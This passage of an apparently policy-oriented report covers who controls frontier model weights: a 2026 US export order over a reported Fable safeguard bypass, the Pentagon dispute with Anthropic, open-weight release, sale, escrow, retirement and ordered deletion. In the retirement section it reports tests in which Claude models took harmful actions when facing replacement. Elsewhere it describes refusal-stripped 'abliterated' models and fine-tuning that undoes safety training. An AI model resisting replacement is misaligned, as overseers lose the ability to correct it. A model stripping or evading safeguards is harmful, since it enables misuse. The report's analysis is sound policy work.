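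The comparison with other models is good evidence against this particular report, because anyone with the report can repeat it, but it is weaker evidence about the general danger. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so a more powerful bypass would have given the public capabilities that Haiku lacks. Anthropic says no tester had found a bypass of that kind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) relays reports that the problem was more serious and that the bypass exposed the ability to find previously unknown flaws. The government's letter gave no evidence that would help outsiders decide which account is right.

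On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. According to Bove, over 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

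Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists them: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

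- It will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

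None of these commitments concerns nationality. The order ended because Anthropic improved a filter and promised closer cooperation. If the department sent the same letter again, Anthropic might still have to shut everyone out.

### Why a rule about foreigners became a ban

An online service knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, but none of these reveals nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but the order covered foreigners in Texas and not Americans in Paris. About one in fifteen US residents isn't a citizen. If Fable's users in the US resembled the population, a block on foreign internet addresses would still have let in that proportion of barred users. A company can owe civil penalties under US export law even for an unintentional violation, so Anthropic had good reason not to try such a block.

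Checking passports wouldn't have settled the matter either, because American export rules normally treat the country's millions of permanent residents as US persons. Mayer Brown uses the term "foreign persons", which in export law excludes them, while Anthropic's statement uses "foreign nationals", which in ordinary English includes them.

A system can enforce an access rule only with the facts it has on record about a person. If a fact is missing, the system must either admit or refuse the person, and heavy penalties for wrongly admitting someone make refusal the only safe choice. A rule that depends on an attribute nobody has recorded therefore works as a ban. The June 26 exemption could take effect quickly because it depended on a list of organisations, which Anthropic could compare with its customer records.

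#### Applying such a rule selectively

To bar some users without barring all of them, a developer would need most of the following before an order arrived:

1. **Verified status.** Each user's record has to follow the legal definition, so it must include permanent residence as well as citizenship.
2. **The same facts from business customers.** One company's login key may serve thousands of employees. The customer has to mark each request as coming from a cleared person, and the contract has to make the customer answerable for the mark.
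3. **A map of indirect use.** Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's briefing, warns that people also reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents and software that routes requests automatically. A foreign engineer might use Fable every day through a code-checking tool without ever logging in to it.
4. **A check on every request.** The server should refuse anyone whose status is unknown, and cloud companies that resell the model have to apply the same check.
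5. **A substitute and a record.** Customers need another model that they have already tested. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to keep records of when they suspended access and what they used instead.

The developer's own staff need separate treatment because, under the US doctrine of "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Employers already hold papers establishing each employee's right to work, but usually in personnel files that the login system can't read. US law also limits how far employers may treat workers differently by citizenship unless a law or government order requires it. The developer could therefore connect personnel records to the login system in advance but leave citizenship-based restrictions switched off until an order requires them.

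Such an order may affect more than the right to run the model. The developer must also find out which foreign employees can open the weights, start training jobs, administer servers or approve other people's requests. If two of the five custodians in the earlier staffing example were foreign and had to step aside, the chance that nobody could be reached would rise from about one in 400 to one in 37. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, cites a New York Times report that the June order could cut off Anthropic staff in allied countries such as Britain and Canada. The order also applied to any foreign researcher who might have helped repair the filter. A better order would, from the start, exempt the people needed to fix the problem.

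A register of hundreds of millions of users' nationalities would be expensive to build and dangerous if it leaked. A developer can avoid most of that cost and risk by checking only the people who ask for its most restricted models, as trusted access programmes already do. The government can help by basing its rule on information the developer has, such as customer organisations' names or billing countries. Such a rule would let some foreigners through, but the more strictly worded June order shut out all Americans as well as foreigners.

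### The legal levers in the United States and Europe

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first export rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but not to models whose weights were widely available. Woodward and Rogoyski write that eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, while countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total restriction. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main duties took effect.

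The underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed in force, and the Commerce Department could still send letters to individual companies. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski regard the June order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The order went beyond existing doctrine, under which a foreigner's remote use of American software had generally not counted as an export. Anthropic complied and the controls ended after eighteen days, so it remains unclear whether a court would accept this broader interpretation.

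Ten days before that letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The NSA director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, although Martin describes this vetting as a requirement. That provision didn't protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

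The government can also ask a developer to restrict access voluntarily. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't think the process was quite optimal. A request needs no published criteria and leaves little for a court to review, which is also true of the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research. Refusing may have consequences. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. No public evidence establishes that the refusal led to the order, but other developers will probably keep it in mind when they receive similar requests.

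These American measures all concern who may receive or use a model. Duties to guard the weights come mainly from elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a signatory can meet this duty. The signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including insiders, much as RAND's security levels do. It keeps a register of the devices and places where unreleased weights are stored, requires more than a password for access to the weights, and audits the list of authorised people and programs at least every six months. The code also mentions limits on the output of interfaces with access to the weights, similar to the egress limits described earlier.

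California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, relies more on publicity. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The developer must follow that framework, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could publish a modest standard and meet it, though its critics and customers could read that standard.

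| Measure | Status | Duty to guard weights | Limit on recipients or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weights rule of January 2025 | Rescinded in May 2025 | Mainly controlled where weights could go | Licences for most countries |
| Commerce Department letter of June 12, 2026 | Lifted on June 30; the department may reimpose it | No security standard reported | All foreign nationals |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Covers the government's own handling of models it receives | Early partners, chosen jointly |
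| Request about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI complied | None reported | Vetted partners only |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding duty; voluntary code | Yes | No nationality rule |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Yes, to the developer's own published standard | None |

A government needs an access rule to address misuse by customers and a security standard to address theft. A developer could fully comply with the June order and still keep its weights on a badly defended server, where a spy could copy them. It could also meet the European and Californian security duties while selling Mythos to any paying customer, although other parts of those laws deal with dangerous uses. The June letter was a response to a bypass that any user, American or foreign, might have found, and the lasting remedy was a better filter.

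### When the government is the customer

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted fewer limits on Claude while the Commerce Department wanted more. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of that disagreement. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

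In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Formal supply-chain risk designations under two laws followed in March.

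#### The two positions

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier that refuses to allow certain uses has a veto over them. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised the concern that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But AFPI quotes him as saying that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

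Anthropic replied that it had based its limits on its knowledge of the model. It didn't consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous use, where a mistake could be grave, and it thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Custody matters here because Anthropic had no technical means of exercising its supposed veto. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic only delivers the model and afterwards can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, which is a separate model, before anyone uses it. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a contract clause, and Anthropic had no way to enforce it technically or to see whether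 the Pentagon complied.

These findings don't rule out a narrower version of the technical fear. A model could decline a task at a bad moment because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic doing anything. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. The Pentagon can look for such refusals in testing, but no test covers everything that happens in a war. This risk isn't specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

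Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Judge Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even if the offer was a concession, calling a supplier for permission is a poor access rule for a battlefield, because urgent action shouldn't have to wait for someone else's approval. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't need two signatures to stop a theft. The two sides would have done better to write the exceptions into the contract beforehand.

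#### The rulings so far

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond first, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate case about the other designation. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Lin's findings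 rule out a remote shutdown by Anthropic, but not a refusal by the model itself.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from the contracts the second law covers, while Judge Lin's decision protects the company's dealings with other agencies and its unrelated business with contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

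Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the Pentagon could still win at a rehearing.

Whatever the courts decide, a supplier that hands over a working copy of a model can in practice enforce its terms only by withholding the next version. The customer can keep using the old one. Losing access to new versions is a real loss for a military that wants the newest model every few months, but the loss is gradual and leaves time to find a replacement.

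### States that depend on foreign models

Most foreign governments and companies have no such copy. They buy a service, and in June they learnt how quickly it could stop. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same moment as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic as the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, add that businesses had no warning and usually no claim under their contracts. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", and the French president said European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

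The direct damage was probably limited, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. But a 19-day outage leaves a service available for only 95% of the year, which no hospital or power company would accept for an essential system. The precedent also affects countries that had no dispute with the United States, since the first letter made no exception for allies.

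Few states can escape these access rules by training their own leading models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single frontier training programme to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Running a model domestically is much cheaper. They estimate that a national facility for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a facility could host either an open-weight model or a licensed copy of a closed one.

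| | Foreign service | Licensed copy, hosted at home | Open-weight model, hosted at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | The developer or its government, within hours | Nobody abroad, if it runs without a foreign key | Nobody abroad |
| New versions | Arrive at once | Need a new delivery and perhaps an export licence | The host downloads and tests them, if the developer keeps publishing |
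| Ability | The best on sale | Equal at delivery, then falls behind | Usually behind the best closed models |
| Safeguards | The developer runs them | The contract divides the work | The host must supply its own |

If a licensed copy must regularly renew its decryption key with a broker in the United States, it can be cut off from abroad even though it is hosted in the buyer's country. The developer will want that control and the buyer will not, so each side's security weakens the other's. They could place the broker in a third country that both trust, or agree on a renewal interval long enough for the buyer to change models. Either way, a government order could still stop the next renewal.

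Open-weight models can be used without an access key, but they have usually been less capable. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to cross. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

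A model somewhat behind the best may still be enough for defence, because sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are most urgent don't generally require the best model available. The gap matters more when an attacker has the stronger model. This could happen if a state is cut off from the best models while criminals reach them by stealing accounts or bypassing access controls.

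Hosting at home also shifts some of the dependence to foreign partners and chip designers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually American, and most of the chips are American designs. But a chip already installed keeps working after an export ban, which gives its owner months or years to adapt. The same is true of weights that have already been downloaded. In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and China could also stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawful copies of the weights, and machines that can run them, instead of relying on a download site to stay open.

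Diplomatic promises help less than they seem to. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe later built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. A contract for an AI service can promise 90 days' notice, but the supplier would have to break that promise if its government sent another letter that took effect immediately.

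It makes sense for most states to rent the best foreign model for work that could stop for a fortnight, such as drafting in a tax office, and to keep a home-hosted model for work that could not, such as defending the electricity grid. The home-hosted model is useful only if staff know how to use it and their software works with it. A ministry can test both by switching off the foreign service for a day of its choosing.

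## Publishing, transferring, retiring and deleting models

A developer can't undo publishing a model's weights, because a state that has downloaded them can keep them. Complete deletion is also irreversible. Retiring a model, which means no longer offering it to users, is easy to undo as long as somebody has kept the weights. A sale is only partly reversible, because a court can return ownership of the model but can't make sure that the buyer kept no copy.

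### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer has none of the powers over a downloaded copy of its model that Toh and Jain list for hosted models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes some partial substitutes. The table compares hosted models with downloaded copies.

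| Power over a hosted model | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
| Monitor use and investigate abuse | Watch altered versions on public download sites; study abuse of similar hosted models |
| Limit or refuse users | Sue those who break the licence, if the developer can find them |
| Update the safeguards | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Mark the model's outputs | Train a watermark into the weights, which users may train away |
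| Withdraw the model | Take down its own download page |

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that a pilot test found almost no guardrails left on "abliterated" open-weight models, which somebody has edited to remove their internal tendency to refuse requests.

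Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened and standard tests often failed to detect it. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service chats could therefore end up with one that answers dangerous questions.

A safety test of the published model reveals little about the versions that other people will make from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to test for the worst misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. In practice, the developer removes the model's refusals, fine-tunes it on hacking or biology, and measures what the modified model can do.

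### What licences and gated downloads can do

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) quote a Meta director who called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized". They add that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms because its models are public.

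The licence didn't stop the researchers, but the damage may have been small. They tuned the model on only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta research executive called a drop in the ocean. Meta has an interest in playing the matter down, but the researchers didn't claim that anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker who used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics.

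To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and find a court with power over them. In this case the first two steps were easy because the researchers had published their work under their own names. If they had kept the project secret, Meta would have had no evidence of the breach to find.

Licences work better against companies that have customers and assets. Meta requires any service with more than 700 million users to ask for a separate licence, and a company that large would be hard to overlook. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 as restrictive, with commercial duties for companies that sell the model as a service. A licence can therefore protect a developer's revenue even if it does little against a foreign army. It must also stay attached to the model, but Tse and colleagues report that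 use restrictions often disappear when people alter a model and upload it again.

With a gated download, people must identify themselves and accept the terms before they get the file. This gives the developer a list of the first recipients, but doesn't restrain anyone who gets the file from them, as the leak of Meta's original LLaMA showed. If the developer also hides a different mark in each recipient's weights, it can trace a leaked copy to its source. These marks can survive some modification, but Tse and colleagues say a determined person can defeat them. Two recipients might also find the differences by comparing their files. A mark still helps deter a university that wants access to the next model from leaking the current one.

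### Building the restrictions in

A developer can't restrict a copy of a model once someone else has it, so any lasting restriction has to be in the weights. Developers usually train the model to refuse, but a small number of harmful examples can undo this training. "Unlearning" trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

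Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because further training can't revive something the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still paste the missing information into a question or let the model look it up. Researchers also have a poor understanding of which texts produce which abilities, so a filter may remove the wrong texts.

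#### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model steadily improved at exploiting software flaws during training, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

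Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
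| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain from the new training. An attacker who can choose among many targets won't be much hindered by a tool that fails on one in five.

One likely reason for the small effect is that general coding skill also helps with hacking. Another is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so filtering the new material couldn't remove what K3 already knew. The more encouraging studies filtered the data from the beginning. The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot released it. Somebody with a good set of security exercises could try to train the missing skill back in, and the two scores don't measure how hard that would be.

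AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is the wrong comparison for judging misuse. The developers of closed models can filter answers and ban users, so an open model can give criminals a new ability even if it is weaker than those models.

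The comparison with DeepSeek's model is more relevant because attackers could already download that model. It suggests that K3.1 Pro added little to what was already available to them. But if every developer relies on the same argument, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases add up, and advise developers to review the trend as well as each release.

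### Deciding whether to publish, and how fast

Some benefits of open weights depend on having the file itself. A hospital can run the model without sending pat

ients' records to anyone, and speakers of a language that companies neglect can tune it themselves. Researchers can study its internal calculations without asking the developer's permission. Security teams can adapt it to old software that nobody else examines. Open weights also keep a few companies from deciding who may use AI.

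NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report, weighed these benefits against the danger that hostile states and criminals would build on published models. It noted that restrictions in one country could drive investment elsewhere, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing. Releases by Chinese developers have since made that concern more pressing. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A developer that keeps its weights private therefore delays the spread of an ability by months. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but the developer still has to consider what happens once open models catch up.

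#### Staged release

The developer can use some of those months to test its own model. In a staged release, it widens access step by step and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

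Waiting costs something, so it should have a purpose. Let *B* be the extra benefit per month of having the weights public instead of only hosted, and *m* the number of months the developer waits. Let *p* be the chance that publication would cause a serious harm *H*, and *d* the chance that a trial period would reveal the danger in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *m* × *B*

With *p* at 2%, *d* at 50% and a wait of three months, the harm has to exceed 300 months of benefits. A model that drafts letters will not meet that condition, but one that might help somebody make a pathogen could easily meet it. The value of *d* also depends on the developer. If the developer has promised a publication date and won't move it, the trial can't prevent any harm, so *d* is zero.

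#### Credentialed access

Credentialed release limits who gets the model. Toh and Jain propose publishing small teaching models for anyone, including anonymous users. Researchers and businesses would register to use more capable models, some of which they could download. The most capable models would stay on the developer's servers, and only vetted organisations could use them. This preserves most of the benefits for students and small companies, but it does less for an interpretability researcher who needs the weights of a leading model and would have to work inside the developer's systems.

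The middle tier is the weakest part of the scheme, because one careless person who has the downloaded file can leak it. Registration therefore suits models whose leak the developer could tolerate. The more general problem, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety under common standards, but no such standards were in general use when they wrote in 2025.

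### Passing a model to someone else

A company that buys a model needs more than the weights. It also needs the software that runs them, the table that turns text into tokens, and the filters that the seller had placed around the model. The sale contract should cover each kind of artifact separately:

| Artifact | What should happen in a sale |
|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The seller lists every copy with its digital fingerprint, then deletes its own or states which it will keep |
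| Keys | The buyer encrypts everything again with new keys |
| Versions tuned for customers | The contract names who may run, change and delete each one |
| User logs | They pass to the buyer only if the promises made to users allow it |
| Known weaknesses | The seller hands over its test results through a protected channel |
| Duties | The buyer takes over deletion requests, court orders and promises to preserve the model |

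If the buyer keeps the old encryption keys, anyone who once copied a key, such as a former employee, can still read every backup it opens. New keys don't help if that person also has an old copy of the encrypted file, so the seller's list of copies is as important as new keys.

The new holder may also take on legal duties if it changes the model. Tse and colleagues point out that under Europe's rules for general-purpose AI, a company can become a model's legal provider by modifying it enough to alter its abilities or risks.

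#### Insolvency

A bankrupt developer is poorly placed to protect its model weights. Its security staff leave, and the cloud company may close an account that nobody pays for. The official who runs the bankruptcy has to raise money for the creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable asset left. They may therefore go to the highest bidder even if another bidder has better security.

The bankruptcy of 23andMe, an American genetic-testing company, is a well-documented example involving customers' data rather than a model. The company sought court protection in March 2025, when it held genetic records on about 15 million people. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect their privacy. A non-profit organisation led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and agreed to honour the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete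 their data. American bankruptcy law provides for such an ombudsman when a sale of personal data may conflict with the seller's privacy policy. It provides for no similar official to examine whether a buyer can protect dangerous model weights, although export controls may exclude some foreign bidders.

Customers may lose access to a model when its developer goes bankrupt, even though American law generally lets a company that has licensed intellectual property keep using it if the bankrupt owner cancels the contract. A customer that used the model over the internet has no copy to keep using, and nobody has to keep the servers running for it. A customer with a copy on its own premises may also lose access if the program must keep renewing its key with a service that closes along with the developer.

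#### Escrow

Software companies have long used escrow in case a supplier fails or stops supporting its product. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if either happens. A developer can do the same with a model, although the deposit is one more copy to protect. The developer can leave the encrypted weights with one agent and the key with another, so that neither can run the model alone.

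The escrow contract should define failure by something an outsider can check, such as 30 days without service or a court's declaration of insolvency. If it refers only to "inadequate support", the escrow agents will need a judge to interpret it while the customer waits. The customer should also have the agents test the deposit every year on an isolated machine, because the weights may be useless without the right version of the serving software.

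### Keeping a retired model

Old models take up expensive chips, so developers regularly withdraw them. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every model that it has released publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company gave four reasons for worrying about retirement:

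- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as arguing for its continued existence, but misbehaved when the test left it none.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
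- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models, so it can bring a model back if it later decides that retirement was a mistake. It interviews each model before retirement and keeps the record with the weights, though it doesn't promise to act on the model's wishes. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept that model available. The Decoder notes that it has made no such commitment for later models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

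#### The security cost

Anthropic calls preserving model weights "small and low-cost". Storage is cheap, since archiving a terabyte can cost as little as a dollar a month. Guarding the weights is the expensive part, because the company has to protect every preserved model from theft for as long as it keeps the model. Its commitment to preserve the weights doesn't discuss this cost.

An old model becomes less useful to a thief each year as open models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones, so a general-purpose model from three years ago would give a thief little that isn't legally available to download. But a version without safety training, or one with unusual knowledge of biology, may stay dangerous for much longer. A developer can therefore review each archived model about once a year and relax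 its protection only if comparable open models exist.

An archive is also easier to protect than a working model, because nobody needs it in a hurry. The developer can keep two encrypted copies offline in different places and split the key among several custodians, so that any three can reconstruct it. The developer has to replace custodians as they retire or die. If too many shares of the key are lost, nobody can decrypt the archive, and the model is in effect deleted by accident. The developer should also re-encrypt the archive as encryption methods age, although this won't protect a copy that a thief has already taken and is keeping until someone breaks the old method.

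Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights ends if the company does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case and keep them until it is safe to release them. The successor would need money to maintain the archive, so the developer should set aside funds while it still has some. The successor would also need the right to refuse a buyer, or a bankruptcy court might sell the weights.

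### Orders to destroy a model

A promise to preserve a model can conflict with a legal duty to destroy it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on data they had wrongly obtained or kept.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It also kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the pictures and the models it had made from them. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a model is a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps what it gained from them. The FTC had already imposed a similar duty in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested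 Facebook users' data.

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data, a definition quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). Later orders against Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo imposed the same remedy.

The words "in part" make the remedy severe. A language model may learn from trillions of tokens, and under this definition a few thousand improper documents would be enough to require destroying it. A strict rule prevents companies from profiting by taking data first and apologising later. But destroying a model that cost $100 million over a mistake in a tiny share of its data is hard to justify, especially if thousands of businesses rely on it.

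The FTC has recently become more reluctant to order companies to delete models. Law360 reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said such deletions are seen as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. The lawyer Margaret Krawiec and her colleagues write that in December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it considered the order unduly burdensome. Developers can't count on this reluctance lasting, because a future commission could return to the stricter policy while the same models are still in use.

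#### Going back to a clean checkpoint

A developer may not have to retrain a model from scratch to remove improper data. If it knows when the data entered the training run, it can return to the last checkpoint before that point and resume training without them. If the data entered 80% of the way through the run, the developer would have to repeat only the last 20%.

Developers usually shuffle their data, however, which spreads the bad examples over the whole run. If *k* bad examples are in random positions, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) of the run. With 99 bad examples, the developer would have to repeat about 99% of the training. Putting data of doubtful origin at the end and recording when each batch went in takes little effort and can reduce the amount of retraining. Unlearning would take even less work, but a method that only hides knowledge shouldn't satisfy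 an order to destroy it.

### What complete deletion takes

Suppose a developer must destroy a language model under an order like the one against Everalbum. Copies of the model and models derived from it exist in many places, and each needs different treatment.

| Copy | What the developer has to do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies | Stop every program that uses the weights and delete the files | An engineer's test copy is missing from the inventory |
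| Backups | Destroy the files, or every copy of the key that opens them | The same key also protects data that the company must keep |
| Checkpoints | Delete all those saved after the bad data entered training | Nobody recorded when that was |
| Fine-tuned versions | Delete the full copies, and adapters if the order covers them | Another team considers the version its own |
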